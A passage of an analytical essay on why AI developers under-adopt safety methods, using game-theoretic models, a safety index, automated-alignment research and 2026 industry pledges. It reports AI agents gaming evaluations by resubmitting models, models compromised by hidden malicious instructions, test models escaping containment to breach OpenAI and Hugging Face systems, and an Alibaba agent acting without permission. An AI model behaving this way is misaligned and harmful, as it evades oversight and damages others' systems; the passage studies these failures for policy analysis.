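Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. Guest and colleagues suggest that some findings that could advance capabilities be shared only with groups working to reduce risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. UK AISI's new research agreement with Google DeepMind could become a channel of this kind. Restricted sharing suits discovery, which may need only a few more research teams, but weakest-link adoption would eventually require the institute to pass the method to every producer, including those it trusts least.

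Hiding a pure two-stage good would only harm its discoverer, so a developer that hides a method probably sees a private advantage in doing so or fears misuse. There is little published evidence on how often this happens.

### Research that rivals can share

Sharing is hardest between countries that regard each other as a threat, but it has happened with more dangerous technology than today's AI. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, argues that this was possible because both countries benefited from preventing an accidental war and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

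AI safety research may be hard to separate from the technology it protects. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research for four risks of cooperating with a rival: advancing dangerous capabilities everywhere, helping the rival catch up, exposing other secrets, and giving the rival a chance to do damage.

| Area | What makes cooperation easier | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, or checking claims about AI systems | It can be limited to claims that all sides already know about | Inspectors may learn how a data centre protects itself, or a partner may plant a back door |
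| Protocols and best practices | They mostly write down what all sides already know | A country may steer a standard to its own advantage |
| Shared infrastructure | General testing software reveals few secrets | A partner may use shared computers to build harmful systems |
| Evaluations of AI models | British and American institutes have already tested models together | Tests for weapons capabilities may leak sensitive information |

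They conclude that verification and protocols are the less challenging areas, though they don't advise against the other two. Verification and protocols would help more with adoption than with discovery. Protocols define what every developer has to do, and verification lets each developer check that the others have done it. In an assurance game, that check could be worth more than another safety technique.

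Researchers in rival countries already work together to some extent. China overtook the UK in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) shows that such researchers can also agree on what to study. It came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed in a personal capacity. The paper divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

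The document calls for faster investment in safety research and identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers would gain by sharing results even with competitors. It cites Boeing and Airbus as a model, since they compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. Its examples of such areas include verification, risk management standards, and risk evaluations, though Bucknall and colleagues consider risk evaluations harder to share.

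"The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities" argues that nobody benefits from AI incidents, because the harm would damage everyone. That gives a developer a good reason to share a finding it already has, if sharing has few drawbacks, but a much weaker reason to pay for a new one, because it can free-ride on research that others fund. The contributors agreed on research priorities, but nobody had to commit money or promise to use the results.

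### Automated researchers

The cost of discovery may soon fall. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and tested it by training a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. They could see and build on each other's results. A monitor rejected methods that copied behaviour from a stronger model or used test data.

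Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. A method that raises a model's score on a test from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the gap. They combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 43% instead of 63%. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

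Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

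Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't a direct comparison. The people had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of the agents' advantage is luck. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would appear about 13 points better than it was. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six human researchers. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so much of the difference comes from comparing a selected result with an average one.

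The cost difference is more convincing. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, compared with $1,200 for one person working for eight hours. Neither figure includes the chips for training or the work of building the tests. Human ideas didn't help the agents much. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

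The agents tended to pursue the same ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Less variety didn't seem to hurt their scores, but it means running more copies may add little when the favoured approach is wrong. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but none of these attempts became a reported result.

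In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It scored 65% after about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so the score may overstate how well the method would work elsewhere.

All ten failures also had existing tests that an agent could use to judge whether it was succeeding. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is broader. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that, on problems people can't easily check, automated research could look compelling but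 contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice.

### If discovery becomes cheap

If these results extend to the failures that matter most, R falls and adoption becomes the main obstacle. The table shows how the chance that the good is supplied changes when R falls from 5 to 0.5. It uses the earlier two-stage example with five producers, b = 10 and c = 3, where the producers have to guess who will pay for the discovery.

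| Chance that willing producers coordinate (m) | Supply if R = 5 | Supply if R = 0.5 | Supply if discovery is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.2 |

Making research cheaper helps a great deal at first, because a producer will then pay for it despite serious doubts about the others. But once R is 0.5, further cost reductions add little, because the chance of supply can't rise above m.

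Automated research could also make adoption easier. Each developer could use agents to fit and test a method on its own model, which might remove the 2 that this work added to the adoption cost in an earlier example. Each producer in that example would then need the other four to be 74% reliable instead of 84%. Agents can also search for methods that do little damage to a model's performance, as Chen and colleagues required. But they can't prevent the losses from delaying a release while competitors go ahead.

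Doubt about whether a cheap discovery works could cancel this gain. Suppose an automated researcher produces a method with a 60% chance of working, and nobody can tell in advance whether it does. Full adoption is then worth 6 on average instead of 10. Even with an adoption cost of 3, each producer will again adopt only if the others are at least 84% reliable.

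## Do all frontier developers adopt the safety methods that exist?

Judging by what they publish, not all frontier developers adopt the safety methods that exist. Of nine leading AI companies, five have published a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and four have described tests that outsiders ran on their flagship model before its release. Any company could copy these measures, so the gaps can't be due to a method that nobody has discovered yet.

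The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July and covers evidence up to 3 June. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents, surveyed each company, and gave the results to seven outside experts, who used their own judgment to weigh the evidence and graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. A company's overall score is the average of its six grades, with an A counting as 4 and an F as 0.

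The table shows the overall scores alongside three facts from the evidence. The five risk areas are biology and chemistry, hacking, automated AI research, misaligned behaviour such as deception, and manipulation of people.

| Company and model | Score | Risk framework | Risk areas with published tests | Outside tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.66 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
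| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 2.28 | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 1.32 | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | 0.88 | No | 0 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | 0.87 | No | 0 | None reported |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | 0.65 | Yes | 4 | None reported |
| DeepSeek, V4 | 0.47 | No | 0 | None reported |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | 0.33 | No | 0 | None reported |

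The scores reflect companies' opinions as well as their practices. For example, one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that statement and still test its models carefully, so the individual facts are more useful here than the grades.

Some of these companies may also be too far behind for their choices to matter. The institute kept DeepSeek in the index although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose the companies. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which may be why it included Mistral. But adoption is incomplete even without those two. Of the seven developers near the frontier on Epoch's measure in May, four had a framework, Alibaba and Z.ai did not, and the index doesn't cover Moonshot.

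### Risk frameworks

A risk framework describes which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, Meta in February 2025 and xAI in August 2025, almost two years after Anthropic. Mistral committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but two years later it still had no framework.

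Companies that have a safety framework define catastrophe differently. One of Anthropic's two frameworks covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind gives no number. If protection depends on the least demanding framework, counting the companies that have a framework overstates adoption.

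Frameworks also differ in who can enforce them. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group, and xAI doesn't say who decides whether to release a model that crosses a threshold.

Stopping work because of a safety framework could be far more expensive than writing one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, in some cases because competitors might carry on. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have durably replaced it. The retreat also fits the earlier example in which every developer used the basic version of a method but not the thorough one.

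### Tests for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI published results of such tests for GPT-4 in March 2023. Three years later, four of the nine companies still had no published results for their flagship models.

The five companies that do publish tests score them in different ways. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model answers three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols. OpenAI compares the model's score with 36.4%, which only the best fifth of the human experts beat. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists try to get dangerous help from Claude Opus 4.7 and judge how useful it was. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below the level it considers dangerous.

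Each company then compares the results with its own thresholds. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical risk, while Google DeepMind put Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold. We can't conclude from this that GPT-5.5 is the more dangerous model.

Government tests are easier to compare across companies. For example, UK AISI measured how far Claude Opus 4.7 got in carrying out a simulated attack on a company network, in hours of human work. The model completed about five hours' worth of an attack that would take a person more than ten hours.

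Developers that test the same number of risk areas also differ in how thoroughly they test them. xAI published tests in four areas, as many as OpenAI, but its hacking assessment consisted of two standard benchmarks. OpenAI used practice hacking challenges, simulated networks and attempts to find flaws in widely used software, and had three outside organisations run further tests. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including a lack of data on automated AI research.

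Developers can also stop using a method. A human uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing people who attempt it with the model and people who attempt it without. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. OpenAI hasn't reported one since GPT-5, and Google's most recent one used Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the nine companies ran one on its flagship model in the index. Developers decide again with every new AI model whether to use a method, while the two-stage model treats adoption as a single decision.

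### Safeguards against biological misuse

Stronger safeguards against biological misuse spread faster. Anthropic first applied its higher level of protection against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Within a year, OpenAI and Meta had also concluded that their best models needed extra protection. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them.

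Tests probably drove this. A company that finds its model could help somebody make a weapon has a strong reason to act, whatever its competitors do, because it could be blamed for an attack. xAI's framework mentions filters but doesn't explain what would trigger stricter ones. Four companies have published no biology tests, so outsiders can't tell whether their models need safeguards.

Companies rarely publish what safeguards cost, but some publish the rewards they offer for defeating them. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one to get GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. These are small sums for a frontier developer. Filters can also block legitimate scientists, and losing them as customers may cost more than the rewards.

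A company that releases open weights may face a different obstacle to adopting safety methods. Users can remove the safeguards, so the company may have to keep its most capable model private. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, all four companies without a framework develop open models. Openness may explain why they lack some safeguards, but they could still test a model before releasing it.

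### Outside evaluation

An outside group also tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all now use outside testers. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for hacking and misaligned behaviour. OpenAI used government institutes in Britain and the United States as well as several private organisations, while Google DeepMind and Meta used private organisations. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it hadn't commissioned any outside tests.

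The direct cost of outside testing seems modest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave outside testers up to three weeks of continuous access and offered to pay for their work. Delaying a release may be a greater burden. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess it. The preview began on 26 June and the public release followed on 9 July, so the assessment delayed full release by about two weeks.

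OpenAI has the final say over what its safety documents report, and outside testers need its approval to publish what they found before release. None of the nine companies had independent experts check its internal tests of dangerous capabilities, though Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Access may be improving, since thezvi mentions in *AI #197* that OpenAI is allowing some form of embedded evaluators.

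The results of independent tests of model behavior are more mixed than the documents suggest. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports findings from Gray Swan, an AI safety company. In tests of whether a model games its score instead of doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, which compromised it 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

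Both xAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks, so these figures are a reason not to treat published documents as proof of protection. Models from the same company can also differ a great deal. The figures provide little evidence about biological weapons or loss of control.

### When models under test reached real systems

The companies that use the most safety measures have also had serious failures. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into other organisations' systems.

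Most of this activity came from an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. This is normal in such tests, because testers can't measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to, but it makes containment and monitoring more important. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI already had a method that could have raised the alarm, but wasn't using it on the internal model.

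OpenAI also had time to react. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour first appeared more than two months before the breach, and that OpenAI blamed poor alignment as much as poor security. Axios adds that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published an analysis, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune: *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Their analysis therefore can't establish what OpenAI knew in May and June. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help confirm what the models had done to OpenAI's and other organisations' systems (OpenAI, 2026).

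OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished after staff were already using the model widely, and the institute's index recommended assessing the risks of internal use beforehand. Outside testing before release wouldn't have prevented the July breach, because the model mainly responsible was never released.

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed cases in 2026 in which models under test reached real systems. These three companies and OpenAI have the four highest scores in the index, so the weakest link isn't necessarily the poorest developer or the last to adopt. However, they also have some of the most capable models, test them hard and disclose more than others do. Less open companies may have had failures that nobody reported. An agent at Alibaba also acted without permission, and reviewers thought the company handled the problem properly.

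A developer that adopts a safeguard has to apply it everywhere it runs a model. Suppose each of five developers runs models in 20 environments, and the safeguard has a 99% chance of being on in each. Any one developer then has an 82% chance of being fully covered, but the chance that all five are fully covered is only 37%, even though all of them have decided to adopt the safeguard.

### Why adoption is patchy

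The five companies with frameworks kept them from August 2025 until at least June 2026, while the other four had none. Under the pure weakest-link rule, such a mixture of adopters and refusers can't last, so the adopters probably gain something from these measures whatever the others do, such as fewer accidents, customers' trust or readiness for new laws in Europe and the United States. This is more like the earlier case in which a method is partly useful to a producer that adopts it alone.

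Cost doesn't explain many of the gaps. xAI pays up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws, but its programme explicitly excludes problems with how its models behave. It could have included them for a similar price. Cost better explains the gaps where a safeguard would force a company to change its business, for example by no longer releasing the weights of its best model.

Lack of skill isn't a complete explanation either. Z.ai evidently knew how to run CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find flaws in real software, because it published GLM-5's score of 43.2%. Anthropic uses the same test to assess hacking risk, but Z.ai reported its score only as a measure of capability. Alibaba and Z.ai also have dedicated safety teams, and both got better grades than Meta for current harms. Skill could matter more for biological weapons tests, which require rarer expertise.

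Some companies seem to disagree about the risk. Mistral told AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit how it develops models, and the institute's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI. They may be sincere, but a company that would lose by adopting a safeguard also has a reason to call it unnecessary. Even believing in the risk isn't enough to make a company act. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported a California AI safety bill, yet reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

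Mistrust explains the retreat from pauses better than it explains missing tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support a slowdown only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. A company in an assurance game, willing to stop if the others did, would say this, but so could a company that wanted to keep going. By contrast, a company learns something useful from testing its own model even if it doesn't trust the others.

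There are also reasonable doubts about whether the methods work. Anthropic reports that its latest models have solved nearly all of one common type of hacking test, so these tests can no longer measure differences between stronger models. Several reviewers doubted that studying a model's inner workings or reading its reasoning would prevent harm, because "detection is not prevention". But a company that doubted the existing tests could develop better ones, and the four companies with no published tests haven't described any alternative.

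A company may take precautions without publishing documents about them. The institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary pledges partly because they follow state rules and technical standards instead. This explains the lack of frameworks better than the lack of tests, because no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier AI risks. Chinese companies may also run tests that they don't publish.

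The table shows how far the two-stage model covers each explanation.

| Explanation | Place in the model | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High c | Cheaper tools or payment |
| Mistrust | Low m | Ways to check what others are doing |
| Disagreement about the risk | Low b for that producer, though the model assumes that everyone knows b | Evidence of danger |
| Lack of skill | Very high c | Engineering help |
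| Doubt that the method works | Lower expected b | Better evidence about the method |
| Adoption that nobody discloses | None | Inspection |
| Safeguards missing in part of a company | None | Internal checks |

A developer's refusal to adopt a safety method doesn't show why it refused, but its response to an offer of help might. Suppose a government institute offered to test any developer's model for free and share the results privately with that developer. A developer that accepted was probably held back by cost or lack of skill. One that declined probably doubts the risk or the test, or fears what the results would oblige it to do.

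## What changes when refusing to adopt brings a competitive advantage?

So far, a producer that refused the method while all the others adopted it has mostly ended up with nothing. A real developer might instead end up ahead, because it can release sooner and win its rivals' customers while they spend time on extra tests or sell a more restricted model. Let g be what a producer gains by refusing when all the others adopt.

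In the example with five producers, where b = 10 and c = 3, a producer gets 7 by adopting and g by refusing if the other four adopt. Full adoption is therefore an equilibrium only if b − c is at least g. If g is 8, a producer that refuses gets 8 instead of 7 when the others all adopt, and 0 instead of −3 when none of them does. Refusing is best whatever the others do, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. All five end up with 0, although each could have had 7. None of them pays for the discovery either, because it would go unused.

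A smaller g leaves full adoption possible but harder to reach. If P is the chance that all four others adopt, adopting is worth bP − c on average and refusing is worth gP. Adopting is then worthwhile if P is at least

c/(b − g)

| Gain from refusing (g) | Needed chance that all four others adopt | Needed reliability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 74% |
| 2 | 38% | 78% |
| 4 | 50% | 84% |
| 6 | 75% | 93% |
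| 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | No chance is high enough | – |

In these figures, a refuser gains only if all four rivals adopt. If g is 4 and the refuser instead gains 1 for each rival that adopts, each rival has to be 90% reliable instead of 84%. The gain may also come out of the adopters' sales. If g is 8 and the refuser takes 2 from each of the four adopters, each adopter loses 5 instead of 3 when an attempt fails.

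The size of g probably varies a lot between safety measures. A developer is unlikely to lose many customers by publishing test results, but a long pause could let a rival take the lead permanently.

### How large a penalty has to be

When g is 8, a penalty of 1 for refusing is just enough to make full adoption an equilibrium again, which turns the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game. At that level, a developer will adopt only if it is certain that all the others will. If the penalty is 2 and applies whatever the others do, a 50% chance that they will all adopt is enough. If it is above 3, the cost of adoption, every developer adopts even if it expects the rest to refuse.

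Paying developers to adopt changes their choices in the same way as a penalty for refusing. Paying all five developers 1 each would cost 5 of the 35 that they gain together. A penalty costs nothing if everybody adopts, but somebody must have the power to impose it.

### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition erodes safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to μ, and each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

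A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of se/μ per unit, which plays the part of g. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

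s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 4, safety is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%.

The table gives the risk of disaster when μ is 4, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
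| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Less enmity (e) always makes the race safer, and fewer teams usually do. A higher μ also helps, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when all teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes few precautions when a rival is close behind.

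Competition also leaves the teams worse off by their own standards. Under the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, five teams with e = 1 and full information each have an expected payoff of 0.11, compared with 0.20 if they all took full precautions. A windfall clause, which is a promise to share very large profits from AI, should reduce e because it makes losing the race less bad.

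The race differs from weakest-link adoption in that only the winner's safety matters. A team that refuses a safety method does no harm unless refusing lets it win. The teams also choose only once and can't make agreements, so the model can't show whether they would keep one.

According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh found in a 2026 model that two firms can race forever when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The earlier result about information differs because it concerns teams that can't make agreements. Such a team may cut its safety when it learns that a rival is close, while a firm that has agreed to slow down needs to see that the other firm is slowing down too. A safety agreement may work best if it reveals what each developer has adopted and as little as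 possible about how capable its models are.

According to the same review, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. The review also cites Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's 2023 model of compute prices and safety subsidies. In the five-producer example, a subsidy of 1 for adopting would raise b − c to 8, just enough to match g.

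People in the laboratory behave much as the race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. If developers behave similarly, the one with the largest g may be one that is trying to catch up, and under the weakest-link rule one such developer is enough to make adoption fail.

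### Coordinating without enforcement

According to Barrett's 2016 article *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, many treaties ask states to act in the common interest, some make their members punish free-riders, and a few coordinate what states do. In slides from the same year, Barrett concluded that the international system is "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination", and that negotiators should use it for coordination. He thinks negotiators have repeatedly treated climate change as a prisoner's dilemma while relying on voluntary contributions.

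States are much better off in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty can sometimes turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The Montreal Protocol helped to do this for CFCs by restricting trade with countries that hadn't joined. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) found that linking a public good to trade produces a coordination game at best.

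In the five-producer example, suppose g is 8 and each adopter can impose a loss of 0.5 on any refuser, for instance by refusing to trade with it. A lone refuser then gets 6, which is less than it would get by adopting with the others. But if nobody adopts, nobody imposes the loss, so everyone refusing is still an equilibrium. A producer should adopt if it thinks each of the others is at least 89% likely to do so.

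The threat also has to be believable. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. This problem could be worse for a pure weakest-link good, because once one producer has refused, the method protects nobody, and the other four may be reluctant to give up trade as well.

For AI developers, Barrett's argument applies mainly between countries, since a government can punish companies within its own borders. No common authority governs American and Chinese developers. An agreement between them is most likely to succeed if g is already below b − c, or if the agreement itself lowers g.

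### Binding promises to match

The binding rules in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, which can overcome mistrust, could also overcome a large g.

Suppose four producers bind themselves to adopt if and only if all the others adopt. If the fifth refuses, so do they, and it gets 0 instead of 8. If it adopts, everybody gets 7. The gain from refusing disappears because it depended on the others adopting. In the paper's two-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is an equilibrium only if both players follow this rule.

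In a weakest-link game where players can contribute different amounts, a player who matches the lowest contribution also avoids effort that someone else's low contribution would waste. Matching the lowest contribution is the only rule that does at least as well as adopting whatever rule the others share and depends only on the contribution that affects the player's own payoff.

When contributions add up, as they might for the total risk from loss of control, the recommended rule is for each player to match the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. If five players have been contributing 10 each and one stops, the other four would drop to 7, then 5, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, leaving the free-rider with no contributions to benefit from.

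All of this depends on the promises being binding. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* studies countries that promise to match each other's emission cuts, and finds that if they can break the promise, it is "cheap talk" and they make no extra cuts. A smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, can prevent this when the contribution is money, because the players deposit it in advance. But it can't enforce a promise about how a developer trains a model, because it can't observe the training.

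Developers could instead deposit money that they would lose if an assessor found that they had refused the method. When g is 8, a deposit of 1 is enough if the assessor always detects refusal. If the assessor has only a 25% chance of detecting it, the deposit has to be 4. Good detection may be hard. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents whose analysis was often wrong or missed key details.

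Quick detection could also replace a deposit. Suppose the refuser's gain of 8 builds up evenly over a year, and the others stop adopting as soon as they notice. The refuser is then better off only if the refusal stays hidden for more than ten and a half months. This wouldn't work in a race where a short lead is decisive, because the others would stop too late.

### What developers promised in 2026

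In version 3.0 of its risk framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in February 2026. Worry that rivals would carry on could explain this decision whether developers are in an assurance game with little trust or a prisoner's dilemma, so we can't tell from it which one they are in.

A more promising case is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. A few days later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, so two companies could make the same promise and mean different things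 by it.

Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (xAI's newer name) signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding. Three of the seven developers near the frontier on Epoch's measure in May (Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai) did not sign.

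### What they carried out

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. The METR staff can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data.

These terms may have taken bargaining. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking, on 5 October, strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

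OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR offers the best comparison because it works with both companies. Its initial study of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI covers one training run, although that is the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledged that this arrangement was narrower than METR had proposed.

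Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, on terms set out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but can't ask it to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

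Critics argue that this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but notes that OpenAI presented it as support for the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

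The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. The deadlines make it easier to see which companies have fallen behind, but they don't add a penalty for missing them.

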